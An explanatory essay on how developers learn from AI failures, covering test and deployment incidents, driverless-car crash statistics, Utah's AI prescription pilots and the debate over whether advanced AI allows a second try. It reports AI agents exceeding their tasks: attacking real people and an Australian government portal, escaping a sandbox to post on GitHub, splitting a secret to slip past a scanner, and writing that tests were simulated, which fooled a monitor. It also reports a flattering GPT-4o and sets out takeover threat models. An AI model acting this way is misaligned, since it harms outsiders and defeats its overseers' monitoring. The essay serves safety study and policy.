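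OpenAI now argues that developers should have to document the safety of each advanced training run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop new and complicated behaviour as they become more capable. Much of an aircraft's safety case can rest on how similar aircraft have behaved, but the behaviour of earlier AI models is less useful as evidence when each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

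### Realistic tests and sealed ones

Testers could avoid all of these break-ins by disconnecting every test from the outside world, but some tests would then reveal much less. A human attacker can search the web, look up a target's suppliers and download tools. If a model cannot do these things during a test, testers may underestimate how dangerous it would be if someone gave it internet access.

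The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave AI agents internet access to make its tests realistic. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. One of the agents was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the company's own incidents, in which nobody meant to provide internet access. Better checks could have prevented those mistakes. AISI took a calculated risk, and a strict rule against internet access would have avoided it but also prevented testers from learning what a connected model can do.

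AISI paused its most dangerous tests. Two months later, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests and a review of their design.

Another weakness of sealed tests is that a model may recognise them. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and gave it to two newer models. They also sometimes took harmful actions, but only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved well on the real internet, or they might have written the same thing there and gone ahead, as Mythos 5 had done. The test can't show which is true unless it is realistic enough to convince a careful model, and Anthropic found that hard to achieve. For instance, some of its simulated people wrote like language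 models.

Agents using a stored copy of the web can search real pages, and nothing they send reaches anyone. But they can't learn how a website or a person would respond to them, and the copy goes out of date. OpenAI's September incident also shows that the copy's safety depends on the barrier around it.

### What a test can predict

Tests are most reliable for comparing models under the same conditions. Anthropic's simulations included these results:

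| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm to outsiders during an impossible task | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Attempt to get out of the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack modelled on OpenAI's July incident | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did better on the first two tests, which suggests that changes in training helped. The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because a test that can't provoke the behaviour will also produce zeros. To check for this, Anthropic gave the same test to a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring, and that model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs.

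None of these percentages estimates how often a model will do harm in use. Anthropic designed the first test, which had no permitted solution, to bring out the worst behaviour it had seen. Most customers never ask a model to carry out a cyberattack, and released models have filters that the tests left out. Anthropic calculated that its filters for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely.

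Another safeguard, a monitor that reads records after the event, would also have failed. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning claimed that it was in a simulation and the monitor therefore classed the actions as harmless. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half. Developers therefore have reason to keep a model's reasoning honest by not penalising it, and to check the model's actions without that reasoning.

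A model can pass every run of a small test and still sometimes fail. Anthropic measured biased reasoning by running each of 12 scenarios five times. If a model passed all 60 runs, and the runs were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent.

Running more tests helps to find rare failures only if the tests include the conditions that cause them. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests found six runs in which a model had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. By the usual statistical rule, testers would need about 70,000 runs without an attack to be confident that the rate was lower than that. But even 70,000 tests properly sealed off from the internet would probably have missed this problem, which appeared when a model was given an impossible task and a working internet connection and was told that nothing was real. Anthropic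 had never combined these conditions in a test. Once it did, Mythos 5 failed about four times in five. Finding the fault took very few trials, but Anthropic knew which ones to run only after the accidents.

Developers can look for failures that do not appear in testing by letting a small group use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model that could pursue one task for a long time. The employees encountered failures that had not appeared in tests before release. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. These errors could do more harm than errors in a sandbox because the model was working with real systems, but a small group of employees encountered them before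 the public did.

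## Errors of AI systems in public use

OpenAI could quickly withdraw its long-running model in 2026 because only a few employees were using it. After a public release, far more people use a system, and in ways that no group of employees would think of. This reveals errors that earlier stages missed, but customers and strangers suffer some of the harm.

### The argument for gradual release

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it now expects a series of steadily more useful AI systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI says that in 2019, when it at first held back the language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, it expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. If AI did develop that way, developers could only practise for the jump and treat current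 systems with great caution.

The company calls its approach iterative deployment. It also hopes that gradual release will give society time to adapt. It doesn't promise to release everything, and says it may limit a risky model to trusted users or release the model's outputs instead of the model.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, so the caution of 2019 was itself a form of gradual release. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage also thought the new argument inclined the company to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Wildavsky had objected to making developers prove that a technology is harmless, whereas Brundage worried about the opposite rule, under which somebody else has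 to prove that it is dangerous.

Another objection is that the developer gets the knowledge and the revenue, while other people suffer much of the harm from the system's errors. People who open a chatbot have at least chosen to use it, though few think of themselves as taking part in a trial, whereas a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has made no such choice. How much this matters depends on how often the system goes wrong and how fast its developer can stop it, both of which vary greatly between products.

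### How many miles prove a car safe?

A fleet of driverless cars would need to drive 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that its death rate was below the American average of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. If the cars had 20 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, they would need roughly five billion miles for the difference to be statistically significant, and engineers would have replaced the software many times by then.

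Companies can find out sooner whether their driverless cars are safer than human drivers by counting less severe crashes, which are more common. In the cities where Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis, human drivers are involved in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about 0.21 times per million miles. A fleet would need only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo started with human drivers ready to take over, then removed them in a few suburbs of Phoenix before expanding to other cities.

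By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the crash data, which give these approximate totals:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
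| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |

The totals include crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo had only three serious crashes, too few to measure the reduction in the first row precisely. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

### How Waymo's researchers made the comparison

No human driver can make the same trips at the same moments, so the researchers estimated how often human drivers would have crashed. They used police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes.

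They also counted vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits another car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as either driver, and comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make its rate look twice as high.

The human figure for injury crashes includes an estimate of unreported ones, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Without that correction, Waymo would have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82 per cent. Location makes a bigger difference. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars in San Francisco have 0.67, which is still about two-thirds below the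 human figure for Phoenix, so the human figures would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

The comparison is with all human driving, including by people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it does not show how much safer a Waymo car is than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day. The cities have little snow, and according to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, since the national average implies only about three over the whole distance.

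Waymo's crash totals are much better evidence of safety than exists for most AI products. They show how safe the cars are, but they can't show how much Waymo's engineers learned from errors on public roads, because the engineers also learned from simulation and from test drives with a human at the wheel.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and ran its routine for pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

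Even a careful human driver might have hit the pedestrian, but dragging her was a separate error and fairly easy to fix. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this.

By the morning after the accident, Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged the woman it had hit, but they told journalists only about the first impact. They showed regulators a video and expected them to notice the dragging without being told, although a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless trips across the country. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and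 Cruise later admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report.

Cruise never reopened its driverless service to the public. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need, so the accident was probably not the only reason.

Engineers could have simulated the accident at almost no cost if someone had thought of a pedestrian being thrown from one car into the path of another. Now every company that makes driverless cars can add this scenario to its simulator. Engineers would have known less about the accident if they had only had Cruise's first account, and the company had a strong motive to withhold some of the facts.

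### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints that the updated model was excessively flattering and supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Training rewards a model for several qualities at once, such as being correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping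 flattery in check.

The combined model also did well in most tests before release. It scored well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI did not test for flattery in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

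The trial mainly measured whether people liked the model's answers, and many people like flattery. Adding more users would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting only a few days could reach many of them.

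OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not undo any decisions people had already made because the updated model encouraged them, such as quitting a job or stopping a medicine. Nobody knows how often this happened, so the total harm is unknown.

OpenAI now tests for flattery before a release and says that bad behaviour can block the release even when users seem happy. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates. It also realised that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

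OpenAI could have learned most of this without releasing the faulty version. Its testers had already noticed the fault, and it could have studied how people use the product without exposing them to it. But OpenAI might not have given the problem of flattery the same priority without a public embarrassment.

OpenAI could withdraw the update easily because nobody had come to rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. This resembles the problem Collingridge described, in which a technology becomes harder to change as more people depend on it.

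### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the app analyses photographs of the patient's face, asks about their medical history and scores how severe the acne is. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments and must refer severe or complicated cases to a doctor.

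*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a staged release with three levels of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI prescribes and a physician reviews the decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

Whether these numbers are large enough depends on how rare the errors are:

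| How often the AI makes a serious error | Chance of at least one in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage should therefore catch a system that is plainly bad at the job. If physicians find no serious errors in the 500 cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that the serious error rate is below 0.6 per cent. Among 100,000 patients, that would still allow up to 600 serious errors. This limit may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would do little harm and the patient can stop using the cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

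Weekly samples are good for catching large, sudden faults. If physicians check 20 cases a week and a software update makes one prescription in five wrong, they have a 99 per cent chance of seeing a wrong one in the first week. If the fault affects only one prescription in 1,000, their chance of seeing it within a year is about 65 per cent.

These figures apply only if the physician recognises every error. A reviewer who sees the same photographs and answers as the AI will probably miss anything that the patient forgot to mention. An allergic reaction starts only after the patient has used the cream, so someone has to ask patients later whether they had one.

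### Pilots with more dangerous medicines

Utah requires more checks where errors could do more harm. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that physicians review its decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen, and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

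A third company, Legion, has the same number of cases in each stage, and each stage has a pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce passes Legion's AI only if physicians agree with it in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. If the long-run disagreement rate were 3 per cent, the AI would have about one chance in eight of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. However, a simple agreement rate gives a trivial difference of opinion the same weight as a dangerous mistake.

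In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They objected that the state had not consulted them, and that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Reviewers could easily miss this harm, because each renewal may look reasonable by itself. State officials replied the next day that the company had to report every month and that they could change or cancel the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

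Doctronic's supporters worry about the harm from doing nothing. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans die preventably each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. The board and the company could both be right. Researchers can't tell which harm is greater from how often physicians agree with the AI. They would need to compare the health of patients who used the AI with that of similar patients who did not.

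Utah has dealt with part of the objection about who pays. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes. This gives Nolla a financial reason to be careful, much as Taleb recommended, and gives injured patients a better chance of compensation.

### The Medicare portal

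An AI system can also harm people who have never used it. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into computers belonging to the Australian government. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, so this case resembles the incidents during tests more than a fault in ChatGPT.

The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to show what happened next:

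| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of records of its agents' training and testing. It told the Australians four weeks later, by writing to an address where the public can report security problems. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

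The breach did little direct damage and revealed a weakness that Services Australia needed to fix, so it could have been a useful warning in June. But for the next 83 days, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it, and might have taken more than statistics. A small error is much less useful as a warning if the people who could act on it don't hear about it.

The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. These are large consequences for a minor breach, perhaps because it was the first of its kind in Australia and because of the delay.

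### Rules for reporting incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June. Such accounts can be useful even when little went wrong. In a case it described in July, OpenAI had told a model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model also read public instructions to post them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It spent an hour looking for a gap in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the method, and several later record-breaking entries in the same programming contest credited it.

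In another case, a security scanner detected a password-like code and blocked the model. The model split the code into two pieces, disguised them and later rejoined them. Other developers can now test whether their own scanners would miss the same trick.

Companies choose which of these cases to publish, and the law requires them to report only the most serious ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI (2026)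 has published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

A short deadline would have helped only a little in the Medicare case. The time limits in California and New York start when the company learns of an incident, and OpenAI did not record this one for nearly eight weeks. Even a 72-hour deadline would have allowed the company to wait until mid-August. California's law probably would not have applied to the breach anyway, because it mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. It also requires developers to inform the state, but not the owner of the computers that their model broke into.

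California's law requires developers to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would be far from meeting these conditions.

Reporting rules for driverless cars are broader. American regulators require operators to report even minor crashes, and in 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. However, these figures exclude near misses, such as a car stopping an inch from a cyclist.

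Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept reports of near misses, but they rely heavily on news coverage. Some leading AI companies also share information about threats, mostly privately, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. None of these sources collects near misses on anything like the scale of NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

### Reading the record of an AI system

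The great advantage of records from public use over tests is that the conditions are real. Real customers persuaded OpenAI within three days that its model was too flattering, which no simulated customer had done. However, the records are much less reliable for measuring how often something goes wrong.

OpenAI's 19 published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out any that the company did not find or chose not to publish. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more cases than one that hardly looks, so a long list may reflect good monitoring rather than bad behaviour.

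AI systems also change faster than their track records build up. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and people's experience of one version was only a rough guide to the next. Waymo's total likewise covers many versions of its software. Its cars now drive about 50 million miles every three months, a distance over which human drivers would have about ten crashes involving death or serious injury. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would notice within months. But at their average rate so far, the cars have about one such crash every six months, so if an update doubled that risk, it could take years to tell the change from bad luck.

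Without a comparison group, it is hard to know whether an AI system caused a bad outcome. Someone who makes a terrible decision after talking to a chatbot might have made it anyway. Developers that release a product in stages can test this by choosing at random who gets it first. Technology companies often run trials of this kind, but mostly to see which version people prefer. To learn whether a chatbot's advice does harm, they would have to ask people with and without access, some weeks later, how their lives were going.

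## The dispute over whether advanced AI allows a second try

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model, and Cruise could reprogram its taxis, because people still controlled both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people would lose this control if they built an AI system that had the wrong goals and could overpower humanity. He expects that nobody would be left to switch it off, find the fault and build a better one.

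No such system exists, so both sides argue mainly from logic and historical comparisons. Most on both sides accept that one error could be final, but they disagree about how much people can learn from smaller errors first.

### What Yudkowsky claims

In *A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI system goals that people can safely live with. A try is critical if the system could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. For example, it might get onto the internet without permission, hack other computers, and use them to build something smarter than itself.

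Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful system as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 per cent. He agreed that people can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but not from the catastrophe itself. He thinks that with unlimited retries, they would find working methods within about a hundred years. For decades, most researchers built neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, with a complicated and fragile function before switching to a much simpler one that worked better. They could take that long because a bad network did little harm.

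He gave several reasons to doubt that early lessons will be enough:

1. Developers can't let a system kill people and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions.
2. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, and thinks of things that the weaker one didn't.
3. Some faults may therefore first appear, or come back after a repair, when the system is already dangerous.
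4. In particular, a system has no real chance to overpower its developers until it is strong enough, so nobody can watch a weaker system face that choice.

Researchers can try to provoke these faults early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only to the extent that they foresee the dangerous faults, produce them in a weak system, and find fixes that still work in a strong one. He guessed that about half of a superhuman system's alignment problems would first appear after it had begun to deceive its developers. Lacking better information, he got this figure by assuming that deception falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear.

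### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), which compares superhuman AI with three historical projects.

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in 1976. Nobody could go to repair it, so its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to manage the ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including a correction. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

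This is good evidence that an error can destroy the means of correcting errors. It is weaker evidence that the error was unavoidable, since engineers might have caught it by trying the update on a copy of the lander's computer. The loss was also fairly mild, because the lander had lasted six years and NASA had planned for only 90 days.

When NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992, its engineers could draw on earlier probes and ground tests, and they understood the physics and chemistry involved. NASA lost contact eleven months later, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had slowly leaked past a valve during the flight, then met and burst the pipes as the spacecraft prepared its engine. No test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky points out that NASA understood its spacecraft far better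 than anyone understands the inside of an AI model.

NASA did get another try, though. Mars Global Surveyor, launched in 1996, carried copies of most of the lost instruments and worked at Mars for nine years. A team's first try can also go better because of other teams' earlier ones. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay described beginners' attempts at a much easier task, building the small satellites known as CubeSats. About half of those launched up to about 2009 never made contact or stopped working within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 per cent, which the engineer attributed partly to new teams buying components that had already flown on other people's satellites.

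The third comparison is with the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. They would probably have stopped a German army of the First World War. French generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest, where they expected the terrain to delay an invader for at least three days and probably a week, long enough to bring up troops. In May 1940 German forces came through faster than that, and France surrendered about six weeks later. The French army had learned from the previous war, but some of those lessons were wrong for the next one, and it had no time to rebuild its defences.

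Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try and succeeded. Having one try does not by itself make failure likely. An army can win a war by making fewer mistakes than its enemy, whereas a spacecraft has to survive whatever conditions it meets. Yudkowsky also mentions French war games that had suggested the Ardennes was vulnerable, so the generals could have learned of the weakness without suffering a defeat, but they ignored the warning.

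In all three cases, people survived who could learn from the failure. NASA kept launching spacecraft, and France's allies fought on and freed it in 1944. Yudkowsky agrees that losing Mars Observer was final only for the mission, and says that with AI there might be no larger group left to recover. The comparisons show that skilled people can fail when real conditions differ from their tests, but not how often this happens, because he chose only failures.

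He makes another comparison that applies more directly to AI. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because someone who hopes to steal the billion has every reason to repay the ten. Unlike a spacecraft, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, and Anthropic has already found that its newer models sometimes recognise a simulation. One commenter asked readers to imagine a spacecraft with a software setting that is on during every test and off during the real flight, built by engineers who can't read the code to see what the setting changes.

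### Learning before the critical point

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that people have to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from failures before it. The second claim does not follow from the first, and Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and ordinary trial and error.

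Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to study and fix the problem. Later events partly support him. For instance, OpenAI caught the model that split a password-like code to get it past a scanner, though the company may have missed other attempts.

Yudkowsky replies that he said only that people would not learn enough, not that they would learn nothing. One of his defenders compared the exchange to asking whether selling some paintings will cover the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but leaves open whether it will bring in enough.

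Marks set out his view more fully in the comments. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that people can lower this chance substantially by using weaker systems to prepare, for example by studying how those systems fail, getting them to do alignment research and strengthening the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky describes ways such preparation can fail but seldom addresses the best reasons to expect it to work.

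Weaker AI systems could do research that greatly increases what people learn before a critical try. Yudkowsky's examples have no real counterpart to this, since Mars Observer could not help design its successor. However, people would need to tell good AI research from bad, and a system already deceiving them might sabotage the work.

People have also sometimes learned most of a dangerous skill safely, as the Wright brothers did with flying. They knew that Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, had died in a crash in 1896, and they were careful. They flew their gliders like kites, stayed low over soft sand, measured the forces on small wings in a wind tunnel, and worked out how to control an aircraft before they added an engine. They still could not remove all the danger, and Orville Wright crashed in 1908, killing his passenger. But a glider on a rope obeys the same physics as one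 with a person aboard, whereas an advanced AI might behave better when it is being tested.

### Whether there has to be a critical try

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines what the phrase means. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker would die and could not learn from the mistake. People don't usually worry about this because bottled water is almost never poisoned. Knowing that a try is critical therefore doesn't tell us how likely it is to fail.

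Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes succeed at complicated things the first time, such as landing on the Moon. They usually do so by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they need. He thinks much of the worry about AI is really that people can't practise this way with AI systems. That is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

A sceptical commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether "one shot" means anything more than that the outcome would be extinction. Others answered with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. The asteroid sets a deadline, but if one attempt to deflect it fails, people may still have time for another. A hostile and powerful AI system, once switched on, might stop people from making any further attempts.

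Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He describes four ways in which this could happen:

| Who has the advantage | What would lead to disaster | Carlsmith's view of preventing the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | It tries to take over | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any single system |
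| Several systems that can coordinate | They all join an attempt | Harder, because people may need some powerful systems to restrain others |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Harder still, because cutting off communication would not be enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | They all seek power, one after another | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with each attempt before the next |

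If no single AI system could ever take over, a critical try of the kind Yudkowsky usually describes would never happen. Carlsmith thinks people should aim to keep any single system from gaining that ability. But if people rely on powerful AI systems to restrain one another, those systems could be able to take over together even if none could alone. He expects AI systems to gain this collective ability eventually if development continues unabated, though people might delay it by limiting how the systems communicate or by relying more on other kinds of defence.

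He adds that the critical try may have no clear beginning. Each new system might have a slightly better chance of taking over than the one before, and people might not know when the risk had become serious.

A commenter who has helped run war games about advanced AI also treats "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. This commenter expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI may help build the next. If each try had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of disaster over two tries would be 56 per cent. People could make a try less of a "first" by running very realistic tests beforehand, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring that contain a failure.

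People can also lose control even if no AI system can defeat them. One reply to Carlsmith points out that people might be able to stop a harmful process but choose not to, perhaps because they have come to depend on it. If they never undo the error, the result is much the same as if they couldn't.

### Problems that stay hidden

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, people will probably fix the serious problems in time, so safety researchers should concentrate on cases where it fails. One such case is a sudden jump in capability. Another is a problem that nobody can see, because the system conceals it or because people don't know what to measure.

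More trials don't help with a hidden problem and can make it worse. Wentworth was especially concerned about training that rewards whatever people approve of, because it also rewards anything that merely looks good to them. OpenAI saw a mild form of this when it trained GPT-4o on users' ratings and the model began to flatter them. The model that learned to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning is a closer example of a problem becoming more hidden, because each penalty gave researchers less evidence of what they were trying to fix.

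Developers may be able to catch hidden problems even if they can't prevent them. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* compares this approach to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It proposes that developers prioritize building and testing safeguards that let them correct course after building or releasing a misaligned model, an error that might otherwise be unrecoverable.

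The approach depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail separately. If five independent safeguards each miss one dangerous fault in ten, all five together miss only one in 100,000. But if one fault in a hundred can get past all of them, they miss about one in a hundred, however many more of the same kind developers add. The same event can also cause the harm and disable the means of repair, as happened with Viking 1.

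Safeguards also depend on people acting on what they reveal. When a commenter suggested that tools for reading a model's internal activity could catch a failure before it became critical, another replied that a company that found a problem would keep going for fear that a competitor would catch up. In several of the war games, the simulated AI systems warned that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the players acting as chief executives overruled them, though a game is weak evidence of what real executives would do. In 2026 OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models after a small error, but only for about a week and a half, and a serious alignment problem might take far longer to solve.

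### How much would have to carry over

Several commenters concluded that the dispute is about quantity, and that neither definitions nor historical comparisons can settle it. A calculation with invented numbers shows why both sides can sound right. Suppose a powerful new system would have 50 dangerous faults if nobody prepared, and developers have the same chance of fixing each fault beforehand by studying weaker systems.

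| Chance of fixing each fault beforehand | Chance of avoiding disaster if any remaining fault is fatal | Chance if each remaining fault has a one-in-ten chance of being fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost zero | 8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 99% | 61% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99.5% |

Developers who fixed 90 per cent of the faults would have learned a great deal, as Christiano and Marks expect. They would still almost certainly fail if every remaining fault were fatal, as Yudkowsky fears, but they would probably succeed if safeguards stopped nine out of ten remaining faults from becoming fatal. Real faults are not equally dangerous or independent, and nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

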